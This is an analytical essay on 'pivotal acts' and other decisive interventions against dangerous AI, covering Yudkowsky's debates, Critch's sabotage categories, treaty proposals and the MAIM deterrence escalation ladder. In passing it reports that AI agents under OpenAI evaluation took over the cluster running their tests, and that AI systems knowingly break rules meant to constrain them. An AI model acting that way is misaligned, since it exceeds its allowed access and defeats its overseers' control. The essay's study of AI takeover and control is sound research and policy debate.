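# Stopping dangerous AI without new physical technology: sabotage by software, persuasion and enforceable agreements

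## What counts as a decisive intervention

In debates about AI risk, a decisive intervention is an action that stops all dangerous AI projects for long enough to reach a lasting solution. The idea comes from researchers who expect unchecked AI development to end in human extinction, and who doubt that ordinary regulation or good engineering at one company would prevent it. Their best-known example is self-replicating nanomachines that spread across the world and melt the chips AI runs on. Nobody can build such machines today. Other proposals seek the same result with tools that exist or nearly exist: software that disables a rival's computers, evidence or persuasion that changes people's decisions, and international agreements with monitoring and enforcement.

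The debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans across almost all mental tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Alignment is the problem of getting such a system to do what people want. An unaligned superintelligence might kill everyone on purpose, for instance to stop humans from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that doesn't involve human survival.

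### Why one safe AGI may not be enough

Suppose one group builds AGI and manages to align it. Other groups are working on the same technology, and one of them may be less careful or less lucky. In a September 2021 conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated that only a very few actors would have AGI for a period of 3 months to 2 years. This was his best case, which assumed that many social difficulties had already been resolved. During that period, somebody would have to stop the groups that built AGI later from destroying the world.

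Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect catastrophe, similarly estimates that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He argues that weaker and weaker actors become able to build AGI because chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. If all the powerful actors held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

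Those were guesses, but researchers have now measured how fast followers catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, compares the best closed models with the best open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. Its *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of around three months in October 2025, and Epoch found a lag of four months for the first months of 2026. The lag is longer in hacking ability. Epoch put it at six to seven months in October 2026, and the British government's AI institute had earlier estimated four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

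All of these figures fall in the shorter half of Yudkowsky's window, but they don't measure quite the same thing. A lab may have a further lead in models it hasn't released, and the lag between today's models may not carry over to AGI. Still, the figures give little support for expecting the first careful group to have a lead of many years.

The worry also depends on the assumption that one unsafe AGI could overwhelm a world that already has safe ones. If the first group could use its system to harden computer networks, detect new pathogens and make humanity more resilient in other ways, a second group's mistake might be survivable, and nobody would need to stop every other project. People who think a decisive intervention is necessary generally believe the attacker has the advantage over the defender.

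### Chips, training clusters and FLOP

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers, until its outputs improve. They do this on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and link many thousands of them into a training cluster. The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second that each chip delivers × seconds of training

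Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the most of any training run for which Epoch has a figure. A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% of that speed, would deliver 4 × 10^19 operations per second and take about 145 days to match that total. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

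These facts explain why so many proposals aim at hardware. Large clusters are expensive and hard to hide, whereas an algorithm fits on a memory stick. But FLOP is a poor guide to ability over time, so a cluster too small to be dangerous this year may become dangerous later. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot in January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than a fiftieth of Grok 4's total. Yet it scored 148 on Epoch AI's general capability index, and Grok 4 scored 147. Epoch labels its FLOP estimate for Grok 4 speculative, and the margins of error on both scores are wide, but the difference in FLOP is so large that it would remain even if the estimates were well off.

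### The definition of a pivotal act

In the alignment literature, a pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's long-term prospects, usually with the help of a powerful AI. The term comes from Arbital, a reference site on alignment for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines such acts as ones that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". An existential catastrophe is the opposite, an event that makes a large negative difference on the same scale.

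Arbital keeps the definition narrow on purpose, because once critics have shown that a project matters less than its backers thought, the backers will be tempted to argue that it still matters indirectly. Someone with a grant for AI safety might write a paper about robotic cars and unemployment, arguing that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI. Each link may be real, but the paper is only one small influence among many and leaves the danger much the same.

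A deck of cards can illustrate the distinction. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for catastrophic, and the dealer keeps turning over cards until an ace appears or some card stops the deal. A card is pivotal if it permanently prevents any ace from being drawn, or if it raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90%, even though the dealing continues. A card that slows the dealing by 1% is not pivotal. Neither is one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, though Arbital calls it highly desirable.

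The site sorts its examples as follows. "Uploading" here means copying a human brain into software.

| Arbital's category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Potential pivotal acts | Enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than anyone unenhanced; building a limited AGI that uploads people and runs them at speeds closer to an AI's, or that prevents all hostile superintelligences, or that supplies nanotechnology with a direct route to one of these results |
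| Borderline cases | A unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies; widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to the equivalent of at least IQ 120 |
| Not significant on this scale | Curing cancer; proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics; a costly and unreliable gain of 5 IQ points; making a billion dollars on the stock market; robotic cars that put drivers out of work |

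A pivotal act need not solve alignment itself. In Arbital's uploading example, fifty uploaded researchers run at 10,000 times normal speed, so each gets about 27 years of thinking for every day that passes outside. They might still fail to solve alignment, but the uploading would count as a pivotal act because it replaces a race with nearly unlimited time to check the work.

World government with monitoring is the entry closest to the agreements that people now propose. Arbital lists it as only borderline and doesn't explain why. The reason can't only be that it would be temporary, since Arbital counts a temporary block on hostile superintelligence as pivotal. It is probably also uncertain whether the monitoring would catch everything and what such a government would do with the time.

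In practice people use the term more loosely. Raemon's *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), a short essay on the forum LessWrong, dates the Arbital entry to 2015 and says the term spread quickly once the 2021 conversations came out. Raemon complained that people had begun to apply it to anything that delays AGI for a few years or decades. One reply usefully corrected this by pointing out that a delay can qualify if it comes with a second plan that turns it into a lasting good outcome. For example, if the second plan will work as long as humanity survives for six years after AGI, then securing those six years is enough.

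### The nanomachines

The example that made the idea notorious comes from the same 2021 conversation, in which Yudkowsky described building self-replicating nanosystems that work in the open air and using them only to melt all GPUs. He told Ngo that this was not his plan, though readers have often taken it for one. The machines would have to operate amid the complicated details of the open world, and he said that aligning an AGI to manage that would be needlessly hard. He had in mind another act for which he said an AGI would be easier to align, but he did not name it.

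Yudkowsky used the nanomachines to convey how powerful an intervention must be and how far it would be from politically acceptable policy. *AGI Ruin* calls burning all GPUs "a mild overestimate" of the power needed, and he points out that if it were not an overestimate, it would be the smallest sufficient act and he could not disown it. Every act he thought strong enough lay outside the Overton window, the range of policies people will discuss as respectable options, and he wanted an example that made this obvious. He also holds that there is no weak pivotal act, meaning one that an AI could perform while too weak to be dangerous.

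In 2021 Yudkowsky added that if the job did not require superintelligence people could simply do it, but that "no such human-doable act apparently exists". His emphasis has since changed. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) argues for a treaty under which a limited number of data centres would hold all the specialised chips for large AI systems and run them only under international supervision. Governments could do that without AGI. The proposal also looks much like the item that Arbital marked as borderline.

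### Ways to stop other projects

In 2022, Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who opposes such plans, described four ways a group with AGI might forcibly shut down its competitors. By "forcibly" he meant using methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication.

- Cyber sabotage: hacking into competitors' computers and destroying their data.
- Physical sabotage: sending out tiny robots that find and destroy AI hardware without directly harming anyone.
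- Social sabotage: generating mass media campaigns that get competitors shut down by legal means.
- Threats: demonstrating a powerful cyber, physical or social weapon and bargaining with competitors to stop "or else".

Cyber and social sabotage need no new physical technology, although both may need AI that is better than people at hacking or persuasion. Physical sabotage as Critch describes it does need new physical technology, but an air force can already destroy a data centre with conventional missiles. Whether a threat needs new technology depends on what the group threatens to do.

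A legitimate alternative to social sabotage is for a company to truthfully show officials a frightening new capability and let them draw their own conclusions. This also aims to change minds, but it breaks no norm of communication. Critch prefers this approach, in which outsiders see the evidence and then help to bring in regulation.

A decisive intervention could also be made by consent, through institutions. Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) distinguishes a pivotal outcome from the act of a single institution imposing it. Several states and companies could each carry out part of a large change. Critch calls this a pivotal process and thinks it safer than a plan by one lab, partly because a lab with such a plan would frighten its rivals into taking more risks. A treaty is the most formal version, but it could be enforced against countries that had not consented to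 it. Yudkowsky says the parties should be willing, if diplomacy fails, to destroy an outlaw data centre by airstrike, and a country that refused to sign would face the same threat as one that signed.

### Three tests

Arbital's definition is hard to apply to a concrete proposal because nobody can check what difference it will make in a billion years. Three narrower questions can mostly replace the definition.

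One test of a decisive intervention is whether it reaches every dangerous project. Yudkowsky argues that a ban must be "effective everywhere", because a superintelligence built in Iceland would be as deadly as one built next door. In his view, shutting down 5% of AI research would not cut the death toll by 5%, but would only mean that everyone died slightly later. This test is hard to meet because AI computing is spread across many organizations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Stopping all five would therefore probably leave most of the world's AI chips untouched. Much of the remainder presumably serves ordinary customers and would take time to gather for a large training run, although developers can spread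 one run over several clusters.

Whether an intervention is decisive depends partly on how long its effects last. The destruction of every advanced chip factory would be enormous, but the owners could rebuild, and by then better algorithms might produce AGI on old hardware. How long is long enough depends on what would have happened otherwise. For someone who expects catastrophe within six months to two years, a ten-year delay multiplies the available time by 5 to 20.

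Another test is whether there is a plan for the time gained. Candidates include ordinary alignment research, enhanced human researchers and Arbital's fast uploads. A fixed delay works only if the plan finishes before the delay ends, and research schedules are seldom reliable. An open-ended halt has a large advantage because its supporters don't need to predict when the research will succeed.

A decisive intervention need not be a single act. Another commenter under Raemon's essay objected that engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with layers of defence at many points, which keep a failure in one place from spreading, rather than with one heroic intervention. A different reply granted that the all-or-nothing framing may be unnecessary, but warned that many vague plans that sound helpful don't get the world out of danger, even in combination. It therefore makes sense to apply the three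 questions to combinations of measures as well. Sabotage that causes an eighteen-month delay fails the test of duration by itself, but it might pass if governments used that time to conclude a treaty that held.

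## The view that no mild intervention is decisive

Yudkowsky's argument that no weak pivotal act exists, which he set out in *AGI Ruin* in June 2022, runs roughly as follows.

1. Stopping every other AI project takes great power, because people about as capable as you run those projects and don't want to stop.
2. An AI that can supply that much power is not safe merely by being weak.
3. If a weak AI were enough, people could probably do the job now without it, and they can't.
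4. So no weak pivotal act exists.

Yudkowsky calls a system "passively safe" if it poses no threat even when nobody has aligned it. He remarks that a sponge is passively safe, but that building one does not prevent a rival lab from destroying the world six months later.

His example of a mild proposal is to have GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, argue on Twitter about everything in a scientifically literate way. He thought this would be "cool" but would not stop Facebook AI Research, his usual example of a careless lab. Even if someone stopped that lab, an open-source group might destroy the world a year later. This proposal is easy to dismiss, since closing a data centre would take much more than better public debate. Proposals to persuade particular officials are harder to dismiss.

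The conclusion is also narrower than it seems, because Yudkowsky uses "weak pivotal act" to mean one that requires AI, which excludes anything people could do unaided. To show that every mild intervention fails, he also needs his 2021 claim that no act within human reach would be enough. Much of the disagreement depends on that claim, which he offered as an observation that he knew of no such act.

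### Power and intelligence

*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, an essay on the case for striking first, examines the assumption that attackers have the advantage by supposing that people could build defences against hostile nanotechnology as easily as others could build the weapons. The nanotechnology example would then no longer support the case for a pivotal act. But a hostile superintelligence would presumably avoid any method of attack that defenders had mastered and choose one where the attacker still had the advantage. Defenders would have to close off every such method, which is much harder than closing off one.

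Another essay, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, describes a similar problem in a world where alignment succeeds. If AGIs obey their owners and nobody carries out a pivotal act, the number of AGIs that can improve themselves will probably keep growing. One reader replied that people use "pivotal act" both for gaining permanent control of the world and for preventing anyone else from gaining it in the foreseeable future. Preventing others from gaining control might be much easier, and a decisive intervention requires only that.

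A more basic doubt is whether a powerful act requires a powerful intelligence. A government can have enormous effects by ordering a company to stop exporting a machine, and this takes no superhuman thinking. An actor needs dangerous cognition to achieve effects that large only if it lacks ordinary kinds of power, such as law, money and armed force. Yudkowsky was mostly thinking about private labs acting alone, which would lack that power, but a lab with states on its side would have it.

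### What people could do now

Yudkowsky reasons that if nobody can solve the problem today, the AI must be contributing ideas that people were not close to having. But an AI can also contribute speed, scale and low cost. If inspectors had to watch ten cameras at each of 1,000 data centres around the clock, they would have about 88 million hours of footage a year, or full-time work for some 44,000 people. Since no single hour of it is difficult, a fairly weak AI could do most of the watching for much less money, and inspection that governments had rejected as too expensive might become routine.

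So it doesn't follow that people could already do whatever a weak AI could do. The example still falls short of a weak pivotal act because the hard part is getting countries to accept the cameras. Weakness also provides less safety at scale, since a million copies of a harmless system, working quickly and together, may not be harmless. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, warned in lectures in November 2026 that there could soon be billions of AI agents better than the best humans at almost everything.

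Sometimes political will is missing. In the first of their 2021 conversations, Ngo and Yudkowsky briefly discussed two acts of this kind that Ngo had proposed. The first was to monitor every potential AGI project closely enough that the United States and China could work on a joint project without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. The second was to produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger that would scare key decision-makers into slowing progress.

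Yudkowsky rejected both enforceable agreements and persuasion. He argued that countries, judging by their past behavior, would not agree to adequate monitoring, and that the monitoring they would agree to would fail once the know-how had spread. He added that the AI contributed very little to this plan and asked why it could not be carried out now, though he then asked readers not to try because he expected it to backfire. He equated "sufficiently compelling" arguments with superhuman manipulation, which he considered just about the worst domain in which to align an AI.

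His reply about persuasion seems too quick. Critch prefers truthful demonstrations, which manipulate nobody, and an AI can give one without understanding the official who watches it. His reply about monitoring is stronger, but he treats political will as fixed, and his own institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has since acted on the assumption that it can change. In 2023 MIRI changed its strategy to seek an international halt, partly because policymakers had begun to discuss extinction risk and governments seemed more likely to act.

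Opinion has moved much further since then. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on his own industry to slow down. *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece in Common Dreams, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within an hour and that Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Among Americans, 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Four in five want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*.

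None of this has yet produced a halt. President Trump, asked about a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay, answered that whoever wins AI wins. Overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, where the Democrats will hold 56 and at least 250 seats respectively. Wiblin expects an override to be pretty hard at today's level of concern, unless Congress weakens the rules until they aren't especially useful. American rules also would not bind other countries. Still, the obstacle here is too few votes, and that can change without any superhuman technology.

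### Other ways to be safe

Yudkowsky thinks an AGI could be safe without being weak. In *AGI Ruin* he compares an AGI doing something pivotal to a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as its operators maintain the properties that keep it from melting down. The builders would run a system that could kill everybody but that they had successfully designed not to. He would accept an AGI that carried out the task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he doubts that anyone is on course to achieve even that.

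Another possibility is an AI that is strong at one thing and poor at everything else. Ngo suggested that developers could build systems that understand the world better than people do but are much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Yudkowsky replied that an AI trained only to drive red cars would still be nearly able to drive blue ones, because the skills overlap so heavily. He thought designing nanomachines and manipulating people were similarly close for the kinds of AI that developers were likely to build first. He allowed that an AI might design nanomachines from a vast store of memorised patterns without grasping the larger picture that includes humans. He called this one of the more plausible miracles, but did not expect it.

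Ngo also raised the idea of an AI that only writes a short, high-level plan for people to carry out. Yudkowsky answered that he could write such a program himself, and it would print "Hey Richard, go save the world!" People could already have thought of any plan that is easy to find. To find a harder one, the AI must have understood many complicated things about the world, and that understanding is what makes it dangerous.

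This applies the weak-act argument to plans, and it has the same gap. A plan may be hard to find because someone must check ten million dull possibilities, which doesn't require deep insight into people. How much useful work lies between those extremes is an empirical question.

Grand interventions, such as burning all the world's GPUs, are also hard to test. Developers usually make an AI reliable by letting it fail many times, but an AI could not repeatedly fail at burning the GPUs without people noticing. Milder measures can be tried more than once, provided that nobody builds a dangerous system in the meantime. Governments can rehearse an inspection at one site, correct the mistakes and repeat it, and they can resume a failed negotiation.

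### Nuclear weapons, bioweapons and computer chips

In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about whether history supports such pessimism about governments. Ngo thought that if Yudkowsky had been told in the 1930s what would happen with nuclear weapons over the next 80 years, he would have called it "insanely optimistic". The natural forecast would have been that within 30 years of the first bomb anyone could build one in a back yard, and that governments were not competent enough to prevent it. Ngo admitted that he could not have found a compelling counterargument at the time.

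Ngo also thought that good options appear as people learn how a technology works. Nuclear arms control is hard to plan without knowing about uranium enrichment. Limits on computing power seemed much less obvious before modern machine learning, when progress appeared to depend mainly on better algorithms. Once researchers saw that AI needed huge numbers of chips, tracking them became a promising policy.

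Yudkowsky agreed that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well, but thought the reasons did not apply to AI. Not every country can mine uranium, centrifuges stayed difficult to build, the great powers had no interest in letting the technology spread, and nobody profits from starting a nuclear war. He said AI yields "streams of gold" that grow as the developer makes it more powerful, until at some unknown point it destroys the world. When Ngo objected that nuclear power also creates wealth, Yudkowsky replied that a nuclear plant has no dial that operators can keep turning up to make more money until, at an unmarked setting, the atmosphere catches fire.

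Yudkowsky said he would be much more cheerful about a few great powers controlling AGI if more powerful AGI brought no more wealth, AGI consisted entirely of hardware, and the button that destroyed the world was clearly labelled. He worries about software because better software steadily reduces the number of chips a developer needs. Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate of a 44-fold improvement over seven years. At that rate, a training run that now takes 44,000 chips would take 1,000 after seven years and about 23 after fourteen. Yudkowsky accepted that governments controlling all the training chips could contain AGI through seven years of such progress if it were less tempting and the button were clearly labelled. After a breakthrough on the scale of deep learning, though, they might have to control individual GPUs.

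Yudkowsky mentioned that the treaties on biological weapons had failed. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk who had joined the discussion, said they had no verification provisions because the powers didn't care much about bioweapons. The Biological Weapons Convention also allowed "defensive" research that he considered basically as bad as the offensive kind. Nuclear and chemical agreements did have verification, and in his view it worked. In the AI equivalent of the bioweapons treaty, countries would sign a pleasant statement of safety principles and then keep building AGI dangerously. Yudkowsky found that scenario incredibly plausible.

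Shulman's contrast helps the case for agreements because it attributes the failure to a missing part that negotiators could supply. But "worked" is generous, since North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The world has survived nine countries having nuclear weapons. If Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, it would not survive a single comparable failure. Nuclear history therefore shows that pessimists can badly underestimate governments, but that degree of success would not be enough for AI.

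### Mathematics as a test

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI and the moderator of these conversations, thought the disagreement had two main sources. One was how easily politics or unthreatening AI could end the period of danger. The other was whether general, "deep" ability is a useful concept and whether it quickly makes an AI dangerous. AI's recent progress in mathematics is relevant to both.

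"Shallow" thinking, in these conversations, means recombining a huge number of memorised patterns. Deep thinking means inventing new concepts and plans that work in unfamiliar domains, and Yudkowsky suspected that a mind capable of this would also notice that it and humans exist. In 2021 Ngo predicted that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly", though he expected this to require new techniques. Yudkowsky shared the hunch that mathematics is shallower than science, but he told Ngo that people prove theorems with the same mental machinery they use to make handaxes and understand each other, so a sufficiently good theorem-prover might generalise to manipulating humans.

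On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026). A week earlier, forecasters had not expected a proof until 2035, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

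This supports Ngo in one important respect. An AI can now do intellectual work that generations of people failed to do, and it has not destroyed the world. Some work evidently falls between what humans can do unaided and what is immediately lethal, so the weak-act argument can't rest on a simple choice between the two. Alpöge could also direct the work. By his account, he guided Claude to the right setting for the problem before it far outpaced him near the end.

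Yudkowsky can reply that Claude is a general model that also writes software, nothing like the narrow theorem-prover he and Ngo had discussed. This fits his example of the red and blue cars rather well. He responded to the news by saying that the methods should make AI very good at anything that can be definitively tested, including improving AI. He compared the result to a private company announcing a million tons of 15% enriched uranium, which is not weapons-grade but comes from a process that might soon produce something that is. Other general systems have already caused trouble. Christiano describes agents that took over the cluster running their evaluation while OpenAI was testing them. He thinks they followed nearly the course that an attempted AI takeover would, although they did not see humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

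Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes the opposite possibility, that such ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract domains like mathematics and coding, so an AI might prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

It is also unclear whether the proof came from deep thinking, because a finished proof doesn't show what kind of thinking produced it. In October 2026 an OpenAI model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full one. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found that it combined many ideas people had already toyed with but never put together, which sounds shallow in Ngo's sense. Hindustan Times reported that his first impression of Alpöge and Claude's proof was that it was completely different, yet Alpöge describes it as a descendant of an older argument. Yudkowsky had conceded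 in 2021 that a shallow system thinking 10,000 thoughts a minute might conceivably match a deep one that has a single thought an hour, though he thought it very unlikely.

A proof of this kind does not stop a rival project, whatever its source. It does not erase data, remove chips or change laws, and the rival can read it too. OpenAI's October result suggests that strong mathematical ability had already reached a second company. Arbital had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an achievement that is not pivotal.

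Yudkowsky said in 2021 that if a machine-readable proof could save the world, he would immediately prioritize building an AI to find it. He had to imagine aliens who would trade an aligned superintelligence for a proof of the famous ABC conjecture to make the idea work. Claude has now produced a machine-readable proof of something at least as famous, but nobody has found anyone who would make such a trade. Proof-writing AI may help defenders show that important software has no exploitable flaws, and a startling theorem may alarm a government, but in both cases people would still have to act to stop dangerous AI.

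### From a pivotal act to a treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares now put their hopes in a long global ban on advanced AI development, which the online *Resources for Chapter 13* of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls "the only real path forward". In 2025, MIRI put much of its effort into the book, conversations with policymakers and a draft agreement (MIRI, 2025). In May 2026, it was still pointing to an international prohibition (MIRI, 2026).

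Their case rests partly on the narrow chip supply chain. Yudkowsky had already granted in 2021 that this might be a valid reason for hope, but in 2022 he wrote that people couldn't just decide not to build AGI because "GPUs are everywhere". *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?* (2025), one of the book's online answers, says that only a few manufacturers make chips suitable for advanced AI, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, sells some of the key technology for making them. Governments could therefore cut off the supply at its source. Another of the book's supplements, *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, adds that watching a few key suppliers would be enough to prevent secret supply chains.

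These statements are compatible if "everywhere" refers to ordinary graphics cards and the ban applies to the specialised chips, which are tens to thousands of times better at AI work than standard computers. But their emphasis is very different, and the opportunity may not last, because companies are trying to open more factories.

Yudkowsky had argued that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons because nobody knows at what point it becomes dangerous. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty proposal, uses the same uncertainty to argue that the safe course is to halt now or fairly soon, well before anyone reaches that point.

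This change of emphasis leaves the argument against weak pivotal acts intact, because countries can make a treaty without waiting for AI. Yudkowsky is no more sympathetic to mild measures than before. He told the *New York Times* that anything short of an effective treaty shutting AI down would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*.

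On this view, even a treaty would be temporary. The online answers to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* state that a monitoring regime can't last forever and that humanity will need another solution. One candidate is to make people smarter so that they can solve alignment. Arbital counts a large enough gain in human intelligence as a potential pivotal act, so the plan may still depend on a pivotal act, and the treaty would provide time to attempt it.

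## The view that software sabotage can hold back a rival project

One government, or perhaps one company, can sabotage a rival by itself, whereas a treaty needs the consent of several governments. People have proposed two forms of sabotage. One is a single strike, in which whoever has the strongest AI uses it to disable everybody else's hardware. The other is a standing threat, in which states keep the ability to disrupt each other's projects and warn that they will use it against any bid for superintelligence. Unlike a strike, the threat can work without being carried out, and it works best that way.

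### A single strike

Yudkowsky's nanomachines would be a single physical strike. Otto Barten (2023) reports in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* that Yudkowsky later described a subtler variant, in which the AI alters every GPU in the world so that nobody can use it to create an AGI. Presumably the advantage is that the chips would keep working for everything else, so owners who noticed nothing would have no reason to replace them. But dangerous and harmless models are trained with the same arithmetic. The alteration would have to block only the dangerous training, or else prevent all large training runs, which developers would soon notice.

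A short forum post, *Pivotal Acts are easier than Alignment?*, suggests that a sophisticated computer virus might disable GPUs worldwide, and that an AI could help make one without being superhuman or able to design bioweapons. If so, Yudkowsky is wrong that no weak pivotal act exists.

The difficulty is that sabotage would have to reach nearly all of the world's AI chips. If a strike had disabled 90% of them at the end of 2025, the remaining 10% would have provided roughly as much computing power as OpenAI was using at the time, by Epoch AI's estimate. The surviving chips would have been scattered among many owners, so nobody could have put them all into one training run at once. Still, a developer whose chips survived would suddenly have led the field.

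Barten also pointed out that the AI might have to keep destroying or altering new hardware indefinitely. He called such a strike illegal, even if a state carried it out, and said that no leading lab seemed to be planning one. He concluded that safety would have to come from regulation, and that rules strict enough to keep almost everyone from building advanced AI could also stop the leading labs.

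One reader replied that an AI trustworthy enough to do research and run industry and security forces could expand until no later rival was able to catch up. A strike would then be unnecessary. Barten answered that people would find such expansion "dead scary" and would rein it in. If the reader is right, a single strike makes sense mainly for developers whose AI can disable the world's chips but would be unwise to use for much else. Giving such an AI access to the world's computers would be risky. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI systems already knowingly break rules designed to constrain them.

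### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (a founder of Scale AI) proposed a standing threat of sabotage, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, states would sabotage a rival's bid for sole possession of superintelligence before it succeeded. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought MAIM already more or less described the great powers' position, and they wanted governments to make it more orderly.

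The argument starts from a state's fear that a rival will gain sole access to superhuman AI scientists. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, argue that such a rival could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond to them, and might even get past other states' nuclear deterrents. It could promise to use its AI peacefully, but such a promise from the United States would not reassure Russia, for example. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do beforehand that would bind it once it was dominant. One possibility is to build the AI so that it won't help to overthrow foreign governments, though he doubts that the United States would limit itself that much.

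Governments may act on the fear that a country with an AI advantage would use it to undermine another country's survival, even if that fear turns out to be mistaken. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls this possibility "trampling" and predicts that officials will worry more about it as AI improves, even while it remains deeply uncertain whether it is technically possible. Loss of control of AI is a separate reason for alarm, and would threaten a country's allies as much as its enemies.

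The red line that gets the most emphasis in MAIM is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation builds the next. Hendrycks's example is thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. He and Khoja single it out because it is the most plausible way for a small lead to become an enormous one. Humans would also oversee very little of the work, which would raise the risk of losing control.

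A state that saw a rival approaching this line would begin with measures less drastic than missile strikes. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), summarises the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and his co-authors had in mind. The table adds spying, on which the other steps depend, and some examples from Delaney.

| Step | What the state does | Software or physical force |
|---|---|---|
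| Spying | Watches the rival's project and judges how close it is | Neither |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly degrades training runs, or pays criminals to damage cables and power connections | Either |
| Open cyberattack | Disrupts data centres without hiding its involvement | Software, though some attacks damage hardware |
| Attack on AI infrastructure | Strikes data centres or the electricity grid with conventional weapons | Physical force |
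| Wider hostilities | Threatens things that have nothing to do with AI | Mostly physical force |

Sabotage can therefore already involve physical force. A state that pays someone to blow up a data centre is using force, even if nobody can prove who gave the order. Delaney's list continues with the assassination of AI researchers, missile strikes and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would wreck electronics across much of the United States.

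Each step also works partly because the rival could escalate to the next one. If a country could withstand any cyberattack and knew that its rival would never go further, it would have little to fear. A purely digital version of MAIM is conceivable, but it would be considerably weaker than the original proposal.

To keep the threat stable, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to escalate gradually, discuss their red lines and tie any sabotage to concrete national security interests. States should also avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation, and should eventually allow inspections. Delaney adds that a government that favoured MAIM could build data centres far from military and civilian sites and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then see what the project was doing, and a cyberattack would be enough to stop it.

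That advice is hard to reconcile with the March 2025 paper's goal of also keeping powerful models away from terrorists. Weak security lets in criminals and terrorists as well as foreign governments, and a government can't easily weaken its defences against foreign governments alone.

### How far ahead a leader could get

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the leading country would get far enough ahead to justify the fear. When they wrote, China was only about six months behind the United States. It could probably also steal an American model, and it might be able to protect its nuclear weapons well enough to keep a deterrent whatever happened in AI.

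Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would change how much a lead of a few months matters. They quote Sam Altman of OpenAI on the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a year. At that speed, a country that began its recursion six months before its rival would be five years of research ahead when the rival started. If AI only doubled the speed of research, the same head start would put it one year ahead. How much the present gap between the two countries matters therefore depends on an acceleration that nobody has yet observed.

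Stealing a model may not close the gap either, because, as Delaney notes, China has fewer chips and so could get less out of the same model. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. But they add that groundless fears of a disarming attack might still make states quick to launch their weapons in a crisis.

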